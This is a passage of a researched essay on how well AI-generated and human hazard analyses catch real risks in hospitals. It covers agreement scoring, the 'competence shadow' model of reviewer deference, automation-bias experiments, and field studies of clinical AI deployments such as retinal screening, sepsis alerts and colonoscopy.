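Agreement can even penalize the better analysis. Suppose that the invented hospital has 70 hazards that follow from the design of the CT tool and 30 that depend on organizational context. The experts' worksheet lists 60 of the design hazards and 5 of the contextual ones. A common measure of agreement is the F1 score:

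F1 = 2 × matching entries / (entries in the model's list + entries in the experts' list)

- Model A lists the same 60 design hazards as the experts and nothing else. Its score is 2 × 60 / (60 + 65) = 0.96.
- Model B lists those 60, the experts' 5 contextual hazards and 15 more contextual hazards that are real but that the experts missed. Its score is 2 × 65 / (80 + 65) = 0.90.

Model B found everything Model A found and 20 more real hazards, but scored lower. Training a model to match the worksheet would teach it to leave out the night shift. The numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever experts omit real hazards and the scoring treats every extra entry as an error.

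Experts who judge a model's list directly can give credit for a hazard they had not thought of, but they can recognize a local hazard only if they know the site. The professionals who rated the hammer analysis had no particular user in mind, so they could call it generic but could not identify which hazards it had missed in any particular workshop.

Reports of real events depend less on the experts' assumptions. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) compares a model's scenarios with voluntary reports from people in aviation. The paper acknowledges that such reports favour events that somebody noticed and survived, and that comparison with past events underrates realistic scenarios that have no precedent.

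| Standard of comparison | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' worksheet | Whether a model can reproduce expert work | Any hazard the experts left out |
| Experts' opinion of the list | Whether the entries are sensible | Local facts the experts don't know |
| Earlier expert analyses | Whether the model adds anything | Hazards that both overlooked |
| Reports of past events | Whether the model anticipates real trouble | Events nobody noticed or reported |
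| Feedback from users | Whether a hazard seems likely at their site | Habits they don't notice or won't mention |
| Observation of the work | Whether a practice exists | Rare events, and changes that come later |

None of the tests by Sujan, Nair, Lee, Collier, Gültekin, Wu and their colleagues compared the machine-written analyses with observations of the work itself. The tests are good evidence about whether models can write a competent hazard analysis, but they provide very little evidence about how many of a particular organization's hazards a model would miss.

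### How much do human teams find?

Human analyses are a sensible baseline only if somebody has tested them too. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared FMEAs by two teams in the same English hospital trust, each covering the use of two antibiotics, with the trust's incident reports from the preceding three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were doses that patients never received, the most common type of failure in the reports, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

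The teams worked in the organization where the incidents had already happened, and they understood the process well. A researcher who followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks, and asked staff about the steps she could not watch, identified the same main steps as the teams. Knowing how the work is done was evidently not enough to make the teams think of a missed dose.

A systematic program might have done better here. The slots in Tetteh and colleagues' tool would automatically produce "nurse does not give the dose", as would HAZOP's guide word "no". Neither would show why nurses on a particular ward miss doses, but either would at least put the hazard on the list.

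Other studies have also found gaps. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a British centre for lung radiotherapy where a facilitator listed 34 failure modes, and the team removed two and added four when it met. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, staff linked their incident reporting to an existing FMEA for more than 15 months and found 16 failure modes that it had missed. The antibiotic teams had not foreseen 9 of the 22 incidents, or 41%, but one study with so few incidents cannot establish a typical rate for human teams. Incident reports are also incomplete, so the teams may have missed other hazards.

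The 59% from the antibiotics study is the share of known incidents that a list covered, while the 19% to 37% from the HAZOP test is the share of a list's scenarios that made sense. A team could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so comparing these figures doesn't show that people are better.

Human lists also vary a good deal in length. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports 378 potential failures in one hospital's intensive care unit and 184 in another's, using the same method. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the units' work. In the tests by Tetteh and colleagues, totals varied about fourfold between models analysing the same three systems. Repeated runs of the same model gave fairly stable totals, but lists of the same length can contain different hazards.

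People also often disagree about scores. In the lung radiotherapy study, individuals scored the facilitator's 34 failure modes before meeting as a group. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. If two people both score occurrence and detectability as 4, but one scores severity as 2 and the other as 8, their risk priority numbers are 32 and 128. Only the second exceeds the threshold of 125 that Nair and colleagues used.

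Shebl and colleagues argue that multiplying such scores is not valid, because they only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Multiplying also has odd effects. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first result to 256 but the second only to 216.

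This makes it hard to treat experts' scores as the correct answers when testing a model. In the radiotherapy planning study, the models' average risk priority number was 110 and the experts' was 36, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Nair and colleagues did not compare either set of scores with what had happened to patients. The models may well have exaggerated, but the antibiotic teams also gave much higher severity scores than the staff who reported similar incidents. Shebl and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a failure may assume the worst outcome, while those who report one know how it ended.

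Many human analyses never take place, so the alternative to a machine-written hazard list is sometimes no list. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of hospital care for children and adolescents, reports that staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA in six months and completed 8. Lack of time ruled out 7 of the others, and in 3 cases the person in charge did not think the analysis was necessary.

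A fairer test of context blindness would involve several hospitals that use the same product in different ways. Observers would record which hazards were present at each hospital. A human team and a current model would then analyse every hospital with the same access to documents and staff, and would be scored on whether they correctly identified each hazard as present or absent. Comparing the results with an analysis of the product description alone would show how much each improved when it could question staff, such as the night radiologist.

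## Mathematical models: people reviewing a machine's hazard list

Developers of automated hazard analysis usually rely on a person to catch what the software leaves out. The tool in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, for example, only suggests scenarios, and an expert must review and accept each one before it enters a certification document. In the invented hospital, a safety officer might get a list of 40 hazards for the CT tool and an afternoon to check it. The officer can strike out a wrong entry fairly easily but will have more trouble noticing that the list has nothing about the night shift.

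*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" to describe how a machine's hazard list narrows its reviewers' thinking, so that they overlook hazards they might have found on their own.

### How a list narrows the search

Siddique describes four effects, which would look something like this in the hospital:

- Framing: if all 40 entries are about images, software and data, the safety officer tends to think of more hazards of the same kind.
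- Attention: checking 40 entries is a task with an end, while searching for missing ones could go on forever. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.
- Confidence: an officer who thinks of a hazard that isn't on the list may wonder why the software didn't mention it, and drop the idea.
- Time pressure: managers see that the software wrote a draft in minutes, so they allow less time for the whole analysis.

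The model covers serial review, in which the machine writes its list first and people read it before doing any analysis of their own. Siddique regards this as the default way of working. The expected share of hazards found is:

share found = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − α × β × η × γ × q_h)ᵏ]

- q_AI is the share of all hazards that the machine finds.
- q_h is the share that one person would find working alone with enough time.
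- α, β, η and γ are numbers between 0 and 1 for framing, attention, confidence and time pressure. Each is the fraction of the person's ability that remains after that effect.
- k is the number of reviewers.

Reviewers in this model keep every real hazard on the machine's list, so they can only add to it. With one reviewer, the formula simplifies to q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × αβηγq_h.

In Siddique's example, a person alone finds 85% of hazards and the machine finds 65%. The four factors multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10, so the reviewer keeps only a tenth of the usual ability to find what the machine missed. The reviewer finds 8.6% of the hazards the machine missed, which brings the share found by the two together to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68. The hospital would find more hazards if the person worked without the software.

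| Effects included | Factor added | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 95% |
| Framing | 0.8 | 89% |
| Framing and attention | 0.3 | 72% |
| Framing, attention and confidence | 0.7 | 70% |
| All four | 0.6 | 68% |

Attention lowers the reviewer's ability the most because its factor is the smallest. Time pressure seems to matter little only because it is applied when the reviewer has hardly any ability left.

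### Checking the arithmetic

Siddique also works out how good the machine has to be for serial review to match a person working alone:

q_AI ≥ q_h(1 − αβηγ) / (1 − αβηγq_h)

The paper mistakenly gives the answer for the example as 0.74, but the formula gives 0.764 / 0.914, or about 0.84. A machine that found 74% of hazards would bring the total after review to only 76%, well short of 85%. The correction strengthens Siddique's warning, since the machine has to find hazards almost as well as the person it is helping.

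Siddique chose the four factors as plausible values and acknowledges that they do not come from measurements of safety engineers at work. The 85% and 65% are also assumptions, and the tests of machine-written analyses provide no dependable figure for either. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact factors. With these percentages, serial review does worse than the person alone unless the reviewer keeps at least two-thirds of their ability to find what the machine missed.

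The assumption that a reviewer who puts in 30% of the effort finds 30% as much is questionable. People usually find the most obvious hazards early, so the first hour of a search should uncover more than the last. If each hour uncovers the same fraction of the remaining hazards, the total in the example rises from 68% to 71%, which is still far below 85%.

The same arithmetic can support a much more optimistic conclusion. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) supposes that a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI system finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated. The share of hazards missed by both is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so together they find 94%. Radpour argues that AI is most useful as a second layer of defence because it doesn't get tired. For a night-shift worker who finds only half of the hazards, adding the AI system would raise the total to 85%.

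Siddique's formula also gives 94% for Radpour's first pair if all four factors are set to 1, meaning that reading the list has no effect on the reviewer. With Siddique's factors, it gives 72%. Siddique and Radpour therefore disagree about how people react to a list. Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on this reaction, and considers uncritical deference to a wrong output the most dangerous case.

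### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares serial review with three alternatives, using the same 85% and 65%.

| Way of working | Who does what | Formula | Printed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial review | The machine writes a list and a person reviews it | As above | 68% |
| Independent analysis | People and the machine write separate lists, and a lead analyst merges them | 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)ᵏ(1 − q_AI) | 88% |
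| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis, and the machine does formatting and cross-references to standards | q_h(1 − εδ) | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person writes a list, and then the machine looks for gaps | q_h + (1 − q_h) × a × (1 − r) × q_AI | 90% |

In independent analysis, ρ (0.3) and s (0.4) represent blind spots that everyone shares, including the machine. In tool augmentation, ε (0.03) is the chance that the machine's share of the work ends up including some of the safety reasoning, and δ (0.5) is the fraction of hazards this affects. In human-initiated exploration, a (0.7) is the chance that the person accepts a real hazard the machine suggests, and r (0.3) is how far the machine is confined to the person's view of the system.

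The comparison between serial review and independent analysis is uneven because the 88% figure is for three analysts and the 68% figure is for one reviewer. Three serial reviewers would find about 73% of the hazards. Independent analysis would still find more, but by 15 percentage points instead of 20. The machine also contributes almost nothing to the 88%. If it found no hazards, the three analysts would still find 87.8% by the same formula.

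For a single analyst, the formula gives 84%, which is too low. That analyst would find 85% without the machine, and merging in a second list can't remove hazards from the first. The error occurs because the formula adds shared blind spots on top of the 15% that each person already misses.

Siddique includes the 40% cut in time only in the formula for serial review. Siddique describes time pressure as also affecting the person's first list in human-initiated exploration, but leaves it out of that formula. If managers cut the time for that stage by 40% too, the person would find 51% instead of 85%, and the total after the machine's additions would be 67%, slightly worse than serial review. Asking people to go first therefore helps only if they get enough time.

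### A hundred hazards

Siddique's model treats all hazards alike, which hides the effect on context blindness. The following extension is not in the paper. Suppose again that the hospital has 100 hazards, 70 generic and 30 contextual. The machine finds 63 generic hazards and 2 contextual ones, so it still finds 65% overall. A person alone finds 85% of each kind.

| Way of working | Generic hazards found | Contextual hazards found | All hazards found |
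|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 90% | 7% | 65% |
| Person alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Serial review | 91% | 15% | 68% |
| Human-initiated exploration | 92% | 85% | 90% |

In serial review, the reviewer finds 8.6% of the hazards the machine missed. On average, this adds 0.6 generic hazards and 2.4 contextual ones. The finished list covers the generic hazards slightly better than a person would alone, so it looks thorough, but it leaves out about 26 of the 30 hazards that come from the way this hospital works.

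A better machine would not solve this unless it also had better information. If it found all 70 generic hazards but still only 2 contextual ones, the share of contextual hazards found after review would remain at 15%. To reach the corrected threshold of 84%, it would also have to find about 14 of the 30 contextual hazards, which it can't reliably identify from a product description.

The assumption that a person working alone finds 85% of hazards may be optimistic. The antibiotic teams that Shebl and colleagues studied had foreseen only 59% of the types of incident that staff reported. If a person working alone also found 59%, serial review would raise the total from 59 hazards to 67, but the number of contextual hazards found would fall from about 18 to fewer than 4. An evaluation that counts all hazards together could therefore show an improvement while context blindness got much worse.

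These results depend on how the reviewer reacts to the list. If reading it had no effect, the reviewer would still find 85% of the contextual hazards the machine missed, and serial review would be an excellent method.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It can lead to commission errors, in which people accept something wrong, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Context blindness in a reviewed hazard list mostly involves omission errors, whereas most of the recent experiments measured commission errors.

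Commission errors can be very common. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

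Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues found a weaker effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI.

The experiment also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. The AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would settle at roughly 50%. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a mistake, since it is generally rational to give well-meant, independent advice half the weight.

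Half of the images had a time limit. Under time pressure, experts did not give up correct estimates more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when it misled them. This fits Siddique's view that time pressure strengthens the other effects. The formula doesn't include that interaction, because γ multiplies the other factors without changing them.

Extra work can also discourage people from disagreeing with a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors. Hazard reviewers face a similar imbalance, because they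 can accept an entry with a tick but have to describe, score and defend a new one. However, the study's participants were members of the public recruited online, and safety engineers may be more willing to make the effort.

The evidence on framing is much older. *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of research from the 1970s, examines diagrams that sort possible failures into categories. If someone removes branches that account for 30% of failures, the estimate for "all other problems" should rise by 30 percentage points, but people raised it far too little. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people with more subject knowledge adjusted better, but still not enough. People in these experiments estimated probabilities, and a reviewer who underestimates what is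 missing might still find it when told to search.

### Code review as a comparison

The experiment most like reviewing a hazard list comes from software development. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some reviewers worked from scratch, and others started from a review by GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cited the experiment as evidence against trusting machine-written reviews too much.

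GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked from scratch, and did not save any time. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They also tended to focus on the code GPT-4 had commented on, and their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who worked from scratch.

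If reading GPT-4's review had no effect, and the problems it missed were no harder than the others, the developers should have found about 71% of the problems (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50). Siddique's formula gives 50% only if they kept about 28% of their usual ability to find what GPT-4 missed. Siddique's factors for framing, attention and confidence leave 17%. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with medians, but it suggests that reading the review does reduce this ability, perhaps somewhat less than Siddique assumed.

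Another explanation for the 50% is that the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, in which case the developers would have added few of them anyway. Comparing how often the two groups found those problems would separate the explanations. The smaller number of lines is better evidence of a narrower search, since difficulty alone would not explain it.

A third set of reviewers received a list containing every planted problem, which they believed a machine had written, and they usually reported all of them. A more capable machine therefore helps a great deal with problems that are visible in its input. This applies to the planted bugs, which are all in the code, but not to the habits of radiologists who work at night, which a product description doesn't include.

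### Evidence against a strong effect

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. Among the nine that found bias, the evidence was much weaker in those that also used experts on familiar tasks. Many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. However, the radiologists who rated mammograms showed bias even though they were experts doing familiar work, so expertise is not a reliable protection.

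A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it is less informative about whether doctors overlooked anything the chatbot had left out, because such an omission might not be obvious in a note.

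A machine's suggestions may even broaden people's thinking. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that lists possible harms of AI applications and shows empty boxes with prompts such as "increased labor?" to encourage users to add more. In a study at Google, 42 people first listed the harms of an email summarizer without help. They then used Farsight or a written guide for a different application, and finally listed the harms of an article summarizer without help. After using Farsight, people thought of more harms that follow from other harms. Because they had no machine list at that last stage, the study shows that people can learn from a machine's examples, but not that they notice what is missing from a list they are reviewing.

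### The missing measurement in hazard analysis

No published experiment appears to have measured the competence shadow in hazard analysis itself. Siddique calls for studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each of the four ways of working, while researchers record how the engineers divide their effort and which findings they keep. Such studies could also test the assumption that reviewers keep every real hazard a machine lists. That assumption is doubtful because the radiotherapy experts discarded the hazard about reluctance to speak up.

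Sujan and colleagues noticed the missing patient transfer even though they had read Bard's list first, which suggests that the effect is not overwhelming.

Having people make their own assessment before they see the machine's seems a sensible precaution, and Tufano and colleagues recommend it for code review. Tang and colleagues used this order in the RiskLens study, and participants reported considering a wider range of risks afterwards. The study had no group that saw the recommendations first, so it can't show whether the order mattered. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own conclusion, evidence and confidence before they see a language model's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or just make people hold more firmly to their own mistakes.

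The hospital's safety officer could spend the first hour of the afternoon writing down what might go wrong on a night shift before opening the machine's list of 40 hazards. This would keep the list from crowding out what the officer already knows about the reading room. An officer who has never heard that radiologists finish the report they are working on would still need to learn this from one of them.

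## Observation: AI systems in daily use

Several research teams have observed how people use AI systems in clinics and hospitals. For each finding, one can ask what an analyst would have needed to know before launch, and whether anyone could have known it. The models in the early cases are now outdated, but much of the trouble came from rooms, telephones and working relationships, which have changed less.

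### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be read, which could take up to 10 weeks, according to a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google's software identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under 10 minutes.

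Google tried the software in 11 clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used it, based on interviews and regular visits over eight months. The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. If a tool rejects 20% of images and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct result for only 72% of all images.

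A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily leave work. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the travel. Some nurses thought the rejected images looked healthy and wasted time retaking or editing them. Images also had to go over the internet for processing, and nurses at one clinic screened only 10 patients in the first two hours because the connection was slow.

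Rejecting a blurred picture is sensible, and a product analysis might well have listed it as a safeguard. It became part of a hazard when combined with a dim room, an automatic referral and a long journey, because a patient who never made the journey could go untreated. The remedy was also organizational. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

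Someone who spent a day at each clinic before launch could have noticed the lighting, the connection and the distance to a specialist. The nurses' standing with doctors was less visible, but it came up in interviews about the old way of screening. Several nurses said doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and they hoped the software would prove them right. "They don't believe us," one said. A nurse in that position may also find it hard to persuade a doctor that the software is wrong.

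A current language model could probably warn about rejected photographs, since the Thai study is well known, but the rejection rate depends on the site. The Hospitalist reports a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist settings. Some of the primary-care images showed an eyelid or the curtains.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the Thai project's software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease in a study of 7,651 patients that ran until March 2020. Google's partners in India and Thailand plan to provide six million screenings over ten years, and Google Research says the model has already been used for more than a million. In the study, though, specialists also read every image as a precaution. A clinic that adopts the software because it has no specialist would need some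 other safeguard.

### Sepsis alerts at Duke and Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognize early. Duke University's health system developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that estimates emergency department patients' risk of sepsis. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* describes months of planning with rapid response nurses from the cardiac intensive care unit. In November 2018, the nurses began reviewing the model's results and passing warnings to emergency doctors.

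Even with this preparation, the nurses did work that nobody had planned. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call it "repair work", because the new system disrupted working relationships that people then had to mend. A nurse from another unit was now telling a doctor which patient needed attention, and some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, she had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

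The nurses worked out new routines that made the warnings easier to accept. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* mentions that they used their knowledge of the team's schedules. An analyst could have predicted some friction by asking who would be telling whom what to do, but the nurses developed their solutions only after they had started dealing with reluctant doctors. These routines made the system safer. They could also lead to a new hazard if a manager who did not know about them replaced the nurses with an automatic message, or if another hospital copied the software without the nurses.

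The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says Duke has doubled its score on the three-hour part of SEP-1, a US standard for treating sepsis, since the launch. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's contribution from the nurses'.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a more widely used sepsis model, built by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model produced alerts for 6,971 of 38,455 stays (18%), but it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

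Wong and colleagues used hospital records, so their study shows how well the model worked but not how staff responded to it. A hospital could therefore find this kind of problem before launch by running the model on its own past patients, without observing anyone. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

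### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Nurses at Duke knew that their work had changed, but people can also change without noticing. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI software helps by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

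Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after getting used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

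| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

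In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as making sure they have exposed the whole lining of the bowel. This becomes unsafe only if the organization fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practising regularly with the AI off and monitoring results separately with and without it.

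The last row of the table shows that even with the software on, the detection rate was lower than before the software was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Loss of unaided skill does not easily explain the lower rate, because a randomized trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth.

The centres may have changed in other ways too. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed places for patients on the waiting list for diagnosis, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and older people have more adenomas. But age probably explains little of the fall in the detection rate. The rate was 35.6% in patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% in younger ones, so the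 share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points.

A bigger gap is that the referral reasons were unknown for 37% of patients. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors had begun to hurry. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. In their reply to the letters, the researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating".

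Two other studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
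|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last stage, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would not help much in a hospital that uses AI nearly every day and loses it for an afternoon, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would still be using it on other days.

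Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the software.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to different figures from the same centre. Doctors without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients were matched but not randomly assigned, so those in the rooms without AI may have been sicker. If the letter is right, however, an ordinary quality dashboard would miss the problem,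 because the detection rate counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one.

The evidence for loss of skill is therefore weaker than the Polish result alone suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of skill loss in clinicians in only that study.

### Note-taking software and a call centre

Hospitals are adopting AI that listens to consultations and drafts notes and letters. In England it is called ambient voice technology, and the country's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an inquiry into it in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that national work has focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. HSSIB also doubts whether the routes for reporting AI incidents are mature enough to reveal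 emerging problems.

The investigators will look at how the technology has harmed or might harm adult hospital patients, and at who is accountable for its safety. They expect to report in summer 2027. In *Building a safer future for patients*, HSSIB's chair, Baker (2026), argues that investigators have to study how organizations buy, introduce and monitor AI, and how automation changes behaviour. By law, HSSIB can protect staff who describe workarounds from having their evidence used to assign blame, which an ordinary risk analyst, human or machine, cannot do.

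HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* reports that the NHS in the Midlands bought one product for 1,239 general practices and 15 hospital and community trusts. Some of these 1,254 organizations give doctors time to check a draft and others presumably do not, but a single description of the product would fit them all. Adoption on this scale therefore makes generic analysis tempting.

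That difference also matters under the regulator's rules. According to HTN, software that only transcribes or summarizes for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device under the current framework. Whether the clinician reviews it is a question about work-as-done. A signature on the note would be poor evidence of review. Dutch medication records, for example, showed a second check in 100% of cases because the field was compulsory.

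A case from outside healthcare shows how automating easy work can harm workers. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its simpler calls to save time. The easy calls had given workers a break between difficult ones. Without that break, workers dealt with one demanding call after another, and their stress and anxiety increased.

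This brief second-hand account gives no figures, so it cannot show how common or severe the effect is. But the mechanism is plausible and would be hard to see in the call centre's data. A log would record an easy call as three minutes of low-value work, and only the workers could explain that it was also a rest. An analyst who asked them before launch might have predicted the result.

### Which findings existed before launch

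The findings differ in how early and by what means someone could have discovered them. The answers in this table are judgments, because no study tested them.

| Finding | Did it exist before launch? | How to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Dim rooms, slow internet and long journeys in Thailand | Yes | Visit each clinic |
| Thai doctors dismissing nurses' readings | Yes | Talk to nurses in private |
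| Epic's model missing most sepsis cases in Michigan | Yes, in the hospital's data | Run the model on past patients |
| Easy calls serving as a rest | Yes | Ask the call-centre workers |
| Duke doctors' distrust of the alerts | Partly | Ask who will warn whom, then rehearse |
| Duke nurses' ways of getting alerts accepted | No | Watch the nurses after launch |
| Polish doctors' lower unaided detection, if AI caused it | No | Compare results before and after, at centres with and without AI |

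Somebody with access to the organization could have found most of the facts in the table before launch. Later adaptations cannot be found this way, although people can sometimes anticipate them. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about loss of skill in 2019, two years before the Polish centres introduced AI, but did not say how large the effect would be or where it would occur. The measured fall at one of the four centres was 12.1 percentage points, while the Norwegian study found no significant fall.

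### What observers can miss

Field studies are slow, so they usually cover few places and limited hours. For an early account of Sepsis Watch, Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. If something happens at random about once a week, a researcher who watches for 15 hours has about a 9% chance of seeing it. The later work with Watkins lasted two years, which improves the chance of seeing rare events, but it still covered only one health system.

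Researchers also need permission to watch. Beede worked for Google, and Elish was collaborating with the team at Duke that built Sepsis Watch. Both reported problems candidly, and without these connections they might have seen much less. But organizations that invite researchers in are probably more careful than average, so problems may be worse elsewhere.

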